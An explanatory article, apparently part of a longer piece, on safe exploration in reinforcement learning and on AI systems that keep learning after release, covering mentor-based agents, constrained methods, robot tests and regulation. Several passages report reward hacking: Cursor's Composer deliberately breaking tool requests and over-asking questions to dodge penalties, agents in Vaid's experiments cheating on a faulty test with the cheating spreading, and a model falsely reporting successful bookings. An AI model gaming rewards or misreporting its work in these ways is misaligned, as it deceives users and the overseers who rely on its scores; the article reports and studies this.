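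The danger remains in simpler settings. Cohen and colleagues note that agents designed for low regret in ergodic worlds are well known to fall into traps when traps exist. R-max is optimistic about anything unfamiliar, so it would head for an unexplored cliff edge early on.

### An agent that stops exploring

The theorem may not apply to a Bayesian agent that maximises its expected reward, because the agent may decide that more exploration isn't worthwhile. In Cohen and colleagues' example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the second action will always give 0, and a chance of $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ that it starts giving 1 on step $i$. The discount factor is 0.9.

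On step 0 the second action already pays with probability 1/4. Trying it once and returning to the safe action if it fails is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, which is better than the 0.5 from never trying. But suppose the agent tries the second action on step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it will never pay is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most

$$\frac{102}{103} \times 0.9 \times 0.5 + \frac{1}{103} \approx 0.455$$

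The agent therefore takes the safe action forever. If the other action starts to give reward on step 200, the agent will miss half the available reward from then on. It estimates this risk at about 1% and accepts it, giving up any guarantee of eventually acting optimally.

Stopping exploration early doesn't make an agent safe, because what it tries before stopping depends on its initial beliefs. A Bayesian agent at the two doors still loses half the reward on average, and an agent that starts out certain a cliff is harmless may walk off it.

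### What an agent has to know beforehand

To avoid a trap, an agent needs information that it didn't get by falling in. The main remedies get that information from different places:

| Remedy | What the agent needs in advance |
|---|---|
| A mentor who explores or answers questions | Someone who avoids disasters, and a way to decide when to ask |
| Exploration near known safe states | A safe place to start, and a limit on how abruptly danger can appear |
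| Constraints with a safe policy to fall back on | That policy, and a limit on how wrong the agent's model can be |
| Shields and fixed limits | A description of the dangerous actions or positions |
| Simulation first | A simulator that includes the real dangers |
| Recorded safe behaviour | Enough data to find at least one safe policy |

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen's own view, in the forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, is blunt: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." A person or another trusted party should do it instead. The paper's agent, Mentee, works this way. On most steps it does whatever its current beliefs recommend, but sometimes it hands control to a mentor and learns from what happens. The probability of handing over on step $t$ is

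$$\beta_t = \sum_{m \ge 1} w_m \sum_{k} \min\left(\frac{\eta\, G_{m,k}}{m},\; 1\right), \qquad w_m = \frac{1}{m^3 + m^2}$$

$G_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor's control, and $\eta$ sets how readily Mentee hands over control. For each $m$, $k$ runs from 0 to the smaller of $m-1$ and $t$. Mentee considers every length $m$ because some facts take many steps to learn.

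Cohen and colleagues prove that $\beta_t$ goes to zero and that Mentee's expected future reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and it would eventually learn all of it if it kept handing over to the mentor at a steady rate. Once the mentor has nothing left to teach it, Mentee can predict what following the mentor would earn and would notice if its own plan earned less. Unlike an imitator, it may also do better than the mentor.

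An experiment tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid. Each square had a 20% chance of being a trap, which gave a reward of −30 on every step forever, and the sources of reward were at least five moves from the start. An agent that walked there blindly would cross at least four unknown squares and have at least a 59% chance of hitting a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on only about 7% of steps.

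The comparison was unequal because only Mentee had access to someone who knew the traps. The experiment shows how valuable that knowledge is and that a little help can be enough. Mentee still has no guarantee of safety when it acts on its own beliefs, because it may generalise badly from what it has seen and enter a trap while trying to earn reward.

A mentor who only blocked dangerous actions would interfere less, and Cohen and colleagues say they would prefer this if the mentor could recognise every danger in time. But people avoid many disasters only because they would never think of the complicated steps that lead to them, and they might not recognise those steps if an agent began to take them.

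*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proved a regret bound for an agent that faces traps, is never reset and can leave some actions to an advisor. The agent uses a form of posterior sampling and takes an action in a state only if it has seen the advisor do so there. If the advisor is always safe and has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent can eventually get as much reward as the best policy, even though the advisor doesn't. The proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and possible worlds. An agent that never saw exactly the same state twice would have to defer to the advisor every time.

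### Knowing when to ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, asked how many questions an agent needs when situations never repeat exactly. Let $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action $y_t$ in situation $x_t$, and let $\pi^m$ be the mentor's policy. The agent's regret is the difference between the mentor's chance of getting through all $T$ steps and its own:

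$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

This standard is stricter than the usual one in online learning, which only requires the average loss per step to go to zero. An agent with a risk of $1/\sqrt{T}$ on each of $T$ steps would meet the usual standard. But over a million steps, its risk would be 0.1% per step, and it would almost certainly not survive them all.

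The agent also has to assume that similar situations call for similar actions. If a doctor has explained what to do about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the same advice is probably right for a 3.1 mm spot. The formal assumption is that using the mentor's advice from situation $x'$ in situation $x$ raises the risk by at most $L\|x - x'\|$, where $L$ is a constant and $\|x - x'\|$ is the distance between the two situations.

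This assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose situations are points on a line divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, which rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help with the others. An agent that meets a million random situations and asks the mentor 1,000 questions has no answer for at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. It takes around 450,000 wrong actions with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000. The mentor is certain to survive. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove in general that if the share of steps on which an agent asks goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1.

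The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy comes from a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning. The algorithm gradually learns which policy fits the mentor's answers and usually takes the action that policy gives, but it asks for help if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended that action. Learning keeps the number of wrong actions small, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps each one from being very dangerous. Both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help then go to zero.

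The 2025 paper extends this to agents that also have to earn reward, in worlds with infinitely many states, traps and no resets. The regret compared with the mentor and the number of questions both grow no faster than the order of

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

apart from logarithmic and other factors, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring those factors, a million steps would take about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten. With ten dimensions, the rate falls to one question in ten only after $10^{22}$ steps. These are worst-case figures for an agent that starts with no data, and Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded examples could reduce them a lot.

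They also admit that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has for complicated inputs such as camera images. It also needs a mentor who always answers before the agent acts, which the driver of a fast-moving car may not have time to do. They suggest that an agent without a mentor might learn from bad experiences that aren't fatal, as someone does after serious food poisoning, but their theory doesn't cover this.

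An unsafe mentor is just as serious a problem, because the agent's regret is measured against the mentor. An agent that follows a reckless mentor off a cliff has no regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell conclude that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If no such mentor exists, they write, it may be better to avoid the application.

### Staying close to safety

An agent without a mentor can start in an area it knows to be safe and extend that area step by step. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* defines safety as the ability to return, so the agent goes only where it can probably get back. Finding the best exploration plan of this kind is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in all cases. The paper therefore gives a faster method that may miss some safe plans. In tests that included exploring Martian terrain, this method explored better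 than classical ones, whose agents could get stuck.

The algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) must also learn which states are safe. It assumes that safety changes smoothly from place to place. A rover on gentle ground, for example, can infer that the ground just ahead isn't very steep, move there, measure again and extend the known safe area. This inference fails if the ground can drop away suddenly.

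Many newer methods use a *constrained* Markov decision process, which gives each step a cost as well as a reward. With $J_r$ for the expected total reward and $J_c$ for the expected total cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Many algorithms satisfy the limit $d$ only once they have finished learning. Safe exploration requires every policy that the agent uses while learning to satisfy it.

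If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the run, a limit of $d = 0.01$ allows one run in a hundred to crash, so the chance of at least one crash in 100 runs can be 63%. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that $d$ should be zero where a violation means a broken robot or a road accident, since any positive limit sets an arbitrary level of acceptable risk. But many algorithms need some violations to make progress, and on the hardest navigation tasks in that work they needed a cost of around 17.

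A *shield* is a filter that checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks those that break a rule. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine this idea with a constrained problem. Their agent, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that it can always fall back on. It takes a new action only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far and $Q_c$ is a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking this action and then switching to the cautious policy. Without discounting, an agent with a limit of 10 that has already used 4 may take an action with a forecast of 5, but it must fall back if the forecast is 7. As its model improves, the forecasts become less pessimistic and it needs the cautious policy less often. Wendl and colleagues prove that the agent stays within the limit in every episode with high probability,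 and that its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) sample many possible models of the world and require each new policy to be safe in all of them. They stress that safety cannot be guaranteed without prior knowledge, because the agent needs at least one policy that is safe in every world it considers possible. Their agent may also never find the best safe policy. For example, passing an obstacle on the left or on the right may both be safe, while every route in between hits it. An agent that starts on the left and changes its policy gradually will never get to the right, even if that route is better.

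### Tests on real machines

In simulation, an agent can make fatal mistakes without real damage. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2020) calls this kind of access to an environment *reversible*, because a program can reset the model to any state and try something else. The real world allows only irreversible access. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained policies with constraints in simulation and transferred them without further training to a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone. The drone flew between waypoints without collisions. The exploration took place in simulation, so the result depends on how well the simulator matched reality. The experiments also didn't meet all the assumptions behind the method's safety guarantee.

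Other researchers let real machines explore. Wendl and colleagues trained SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a simulator. Across five training runs, the car learned to earn about twice that policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout. Vignola and colleagues used a similar car but started from recorded drives instead of a simulator. In three runs, their agent also improved on its starting policy and stayed safe. Collision costs were higher in a version that ignored the disagreement between its networks and checked safety only against its average estimate.

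Robot arms often use simpler protection. *ENPIRE* (2026) restricts each robot to a safe range of positions and movements, and leaving this range ends the attempt and triggers an automatic reset. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses geometric rules to keep the robot safe, and the robot replays successful parts of a recorded demonstration when it gets stuck. Such rules work well on a table whose dangers the designer can list, but they don't protect against dangers nobody foresaw.

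None of these tests on learning machines involved a true trap. A small car that hits a tyre loses some speed, and someone can put it back at the start. Both race-car methods learn in separate episodes and need these resets, and both teams say that learning without resets is still an unsolved problem.

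## Systems that keep learning while in use

A product that learns from its customers can't start over after every attempt, as the race cars could, because each trial happens during somebody's working day. Its makers therefore have to decide whether it should keep learning after release, and how fast.

A *frozen* model keeps the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) until the company that runs it replaces it. With *batch retraining*, the company collects records of how people use the model, trains a new version on them, and releases the new version. With *continuous updating*, the weights change while people are using the system.

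Most large language models are frozen while in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. But companies may also collect users' feedback and train the next version on it, and this batch retraining differs from learning while in use mainly in speed. If each version's answers help produce the training data for the next, the series of versions is an active learner, though it may take months to learn from its actions.

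### What a frozen model can pick up

A frozen model can still change its behaviour during a task, because its output depends on its context, which is all the text it is working from. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues count this as a form of continual learning in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. The change lasts until the session ends, or longer if the system saves notes that it can read in later sessions.

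A shared record of earlier work can greatly change how AI agents behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass, and forbade them to write code just to satisfy it. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna broke this rule 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record, 94% of agents cheated if the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% if it showed only honest work. Models differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

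The agents' weights never changed, so the habit had to be in the context. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when they moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Among agents whose first record had been empty, 32% did. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. Starting a new session therefore removed most of the habit, which would be much harder if the habit were in the weights.

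### Learning from programmers

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described how it retrains two systems on its users' reactions. All the figures come from Cursor.

The first system, Tab, predicts what a programmer will do next and may show a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It runs whenever someone types or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day. It used to make many unwanted suggestions. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain considered adding a separate filter to hide suggestions that users would probably reject, but decided instead to train Tab to make fewer such suggestions.

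In their simplified account, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing a suggestion is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether it leads to more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

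Tab learns by a *policy gradient* method, which adjusts the weights $\theta$ in the direction that raises the average reward $J$ fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J = E_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

The model picks its actions partly at random, and training then makes each action more likely if it earned a positive reward and less likely if it earned a negative one. The formula for this update is correct only for actions that the current policy chose (on-policy data), so Cursor has to release each new version to users and collect fresh data before the next update. This takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 updates a day.

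The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its accept rate was 28% higher. Users therefore accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer to reject. For example, if they had been accepting 30 out of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70.

Exploration also inconveniences users. When Tab shows nothing, it doesn't learn whether the user would have accepted its suggestion, just as the greedy bandit agent learns nothing about an arm it has abandoned. It has to show some doubtful suggestions to learn which ones are worth showing. If exploration led to an unwanted suggestion in only one request in a thousand, that would be 400,000 interruptions a day. Each is trivial and the programmer can ignore it, so exploration is much safer in Tab than in a system whose mistakes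 can't be undone.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Cursor's other system, Composer, is an agent that edits code and runs commands. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor, March 2026) explains that a computer is easy to simulate but the person using it is not. Training on real use avoids the errors of a simulated user.

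In each cycle, Cursor collected billions of tokens from people's use of the current model, turned their reactions into rewards and updated the model's weights. It then tested the new version and released it if the tests showed no significant decline. Each cycle took about five hours.

Cursor checked the result with an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. For Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The post gives neither the starting rates nor margins of error, so it's hard to judge how much users gained.

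Composer also found two ways to get better scores without doing better work. One involved its requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first left examples with incorrectly written requests out of the training data, so Composer learned to write broken requests on purpose when it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success. An honest attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken request earns nothing. Cursor fixed this by counting broken requests as failures.

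In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on its edits, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward didn't discourage asking too often. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

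In both cases Composer could influence which of its failures counted. This resembles the riggable learning processes described earlier, except that Composer influenced the data rather than the definition of the goal. Tab's reward also lets it avoid a penalty by doing nothing, but Tab's designers wanted that.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real use increases the incentive to cheat but also makes cheating more likely to be caught. A simulated test records a higher score when a model cheats, whereas people who need working code will object. But people can object only to failures they notice. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, simulated users gave good ratings to a model that falsely reported successful bookings. Similarly, a programmer may accept an edit with a security flaw and keep it for months, and the reward would count the edit as a success.

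### When outputs become data

In a *feedback loop*, a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from or acts on. Every active learner is in such a loop. The loop can be useful because a learner that acts on a mistake may get the evidence to correct it, but it does harm when the learner's output hides that evidence.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police have recorded 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. Each day, a program sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crimes, and the patrol finds and records one more crime there. After 100 days, the records show 111 crimes in the first district and still 10 in the second. Each day the records seem to give more support to the program's prediction that the first district has more crime, even though the two districts have the same amount.

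More data from the same policy would make the mistake worse. To correct it, the program has to count crimes per day of patrol and sometimes send the patrol to the other district. In ten days there, the patrol would find ten crimes, the same daily rate as in the first district.

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested a published crime-prediction algorithm on police records of drug offences in Oakland, California. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although survey data suggested that drug use was similar in both groups. To simulate what extra patrols might find, they then raised the number of recorded crimes by 20% in the places the algorithm targeted. The algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated there. The simulation shows how predictions and patrols could reinforce each other, but it did not measure this effect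 in an actual police force.

Vaid measured a feedback loop among language-model agents as it happened. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent worked on a problem for several rounds and could see the code six neighbours had written in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

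Copying was probably not the only reason agents cheated. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when the record was empty, so seeing others fail seems to have encouraged some of them. When the planted honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But if a company trained its next model on the accepted work from the first problem, the cheating could pass from the context into that model's weights.

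### A robot that improves at its job

Practice on the job could matter even more for robots, because a robot trained only to copy people makes small mistakes that lead to larger ones. Physical Intelligence trains *π\*0.6* (2025) with a method called Recap, which combines demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts. In their paper on the system, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) explain how the robot can learn from attempts that went badly.

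Each step has a reward of −1 until the task is done, and a failure brings a large penalty. A neural network learns from observed returns to estimate the value of each situation, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps still to go. The method then compares what the robot achieved over a stretch of $N$ steps with what the network had expected. The difference is the *advantage*:

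$$A = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. Suppose the network predicts 100 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, so the robot is ten steps ahead of the first prediction. If the second prediction is 105 instead, perhaps because the robot dropped something, the advantage is −15.

The method labels an action as good if its advantage is above a threshold for the task, and as bad otherwise. The robot's policy trains on all the actions and their labels. Bad attempts are still useful because the policy learns to tell them from good ones. When the robot is in use, the policy's input always includes the label "good". A person can also take over to correct a mistake, and the method always labels these corrections as good.

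Learning from practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on two of the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso. On a simpler task with T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds without human corrections, and successes per hour rose by 50%. In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt that started in a position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break, and another assembled 59 boxes for chocolates in a factory.

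The robots still needed people to judge whether each attempt had succeeded and to reset the scene for the next one. One robot knocked over a water filter while trying to take it out of a refrigerator. Someone can put that right, but a robot learning in people's homes would sooner or later break something valuable. The exploration was also simple, relying on randomness in the policy and on human corrections, so the robot could easily miss a good technique that nobody showed it.

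Recap retrains in batches, with the robot collecting data first and learning from it afterwards. A round of policy training used about 200 hours of computing on a powerful graphics chip. Each round started from the original pre-trained model, because building on the previous round's version could make the policy drift. In a later post on a faster method, Physical Intelligence describes improving one difficult stage of a skill, such as lining up a screwdriver, with hours or even minutes of data. The company suggests that this kind of learning could happen while the robot is at work.

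### The dispute over continual learning

Richard Sutton, whose 1988 paper set out temporal-difference learning, thinks it's a mistake to treat learning as a phase that ends. "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. According to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, Sutton left the company Keen in July 2026 to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power. His former student Khurram Javed co-founded the new company, Oak Lab.

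Their main argument is the *big world hypothesis*. In many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, according to a summary of a talk by Javed in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023). The agent can't store the right answer for every situation, so it needs an approximation that suits its current situation and has to change that approximation when the situation changes.

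An example shows why this holds even if the world never changes. Suppose an agent can remember only one number, which it uses to predict the temperature. It travels between towns, some always at 10 degrees and the others always at 30, and stays 100 days in each before moving to a town with the other temperature. The best fixed prediction, 20 degrees, is wrong by 10 degrees every day. An agent that predicts yesterday's temperature is wrong by 20 degrees on the day it arrives and then correct for 99 days, for an average error of 0.2 degrees.

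However, a frozen model can do the same if yesterday's temperature is in its context. The example shows that an agent with limited memory should keep updating something, but not that it must update its weights. In reply to Sutton's earlier arguments, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other, since a model of what people do can give a learner a useful starting point. He also thought that some future form of fine-tuning during use might achieve the same result as continual learning. Sutton and Javed are more sceptical of human-made shortcuts, and call training on synthetic data "a big mistake" because they think no simulator can match the complexity of the world.

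One technical obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old skills when it learns new ones because both depend on the same weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes two common workarounds. Developers mix old data with the new, or they freeze the original model and train a small set of extra weights. Neither lets a model learn indefinitely from all the new data it receives.

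A separate problem is *loss of plasticity*, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning anything new. The Alberta research institute Amii reports that such networks also fail to relearn what they have forgotten. Partial resets can help, as with the exploration networks in DEVOTE. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues developed *continual backpropagation*, an algorithm that regularly resets a small share of little-used units. Its best-known results concern plasticity, though Sutton says that the ideas behind it make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". A network that can always learn something new may still overwrite what it knew, so Oak Lab would have to show that a large model can both keep learning and retain what it has learned.

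The strongest case for frozen releases is that when an outside body tests a frozen model, it tests the same model that people will use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons. The assistant gradually learns to refuse less, although nobody has attacked it or decided that it should, and its test results no longer describe the model in use.

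Preventing forgetting wouldn't solve this problem, because the assistant could remember all its safety training and still learn from its users that refusing is usually a mistake. Changes can also spread unexpectedly. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that began to talk more about goblins after developers rewarded it for a "nerdy" personality.

Faster updates leave less time for testing. If a thorough evaluation took two weeks, a system with a five-hour cycle would have gone through 67 versions by the time the results came in. Quick tests before each release can miss slow changes. Suppose a version passes if it scores no more than 0.1 points below the one before. After 144 releases, about a month's worth, the score could be about 14 points lower even though every version passed.

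Comparing every version with the one evaluators first tested would catch this decline. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a system may drift from that version before someone has to evaluate it again. It also suggests keeping detailed logs of what the system learned, and using separate parts for safety behaviour and new learning. It admits that none of these ideas is fully developed. Constant testing also has a problem, because a model that learns from every interaction can learn to recognise tests.

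Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes as well as how it behaves at release. Evaluators would put copies through many possible histories in simulation, some with ordinary users and some with hostile ones, and measure how often the copies come to behave badly. After release, a monitor would try to forecast how each copy's behaviour would change. They warn that this may be very hard if small differences in experience lead to large differences in behaviour, much as small differences can grow large in some physical systems. One of the yoked experiments gives some reason for that worry, since a small difference in starting weights eventually made a large difference to performance.

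### What official rules ask

The EU's AI Act directly addresses continued learning, but only in "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, harmful feedback loops in which biased outputs may influence later inputs. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system that is biased against one group. If its developers retrain it on its own recommendations, the bias may grow.

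A high-risk system must also pass a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, and must be assessed again after a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Recital 128* exempts changes due to continued learning if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The binding clause, Article 43(4), requires the technical documentation to include these changes (copy in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*).

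Since nobody can list in advance the weights a system will learn, a provider can more realistically describe what may change, within what limits, and how it will check the changes. The exception therefore suits batch retraining with fixed tests better than the open-ended learning that Sutton wants. The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and doesn't mention weights, so on a broad reading it could also cover a model with frozen weights that changes its behaviour by keeping notes.

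Providers still have duties after a system is approved. Another recital, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls monitoring after release "key" to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn, but these duties don't apply yet. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that the EU amended the Act in July 2026, and *The National Law Review* reported that month that the amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

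In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* when it applies to sell a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time.

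For example, a plan for a heart monitor might let the manufacturer retrain it every month on new recordings, as long as each version still detects at least 95% of the irregular heartbeats in a fixed test set. The plan wouldn't cover using the monitor to detect a different disease. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains which changes still require a new submission. The guidance isn't binding, and the law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the FDA says its guidance documents don't create legally enforceable responsibilities.
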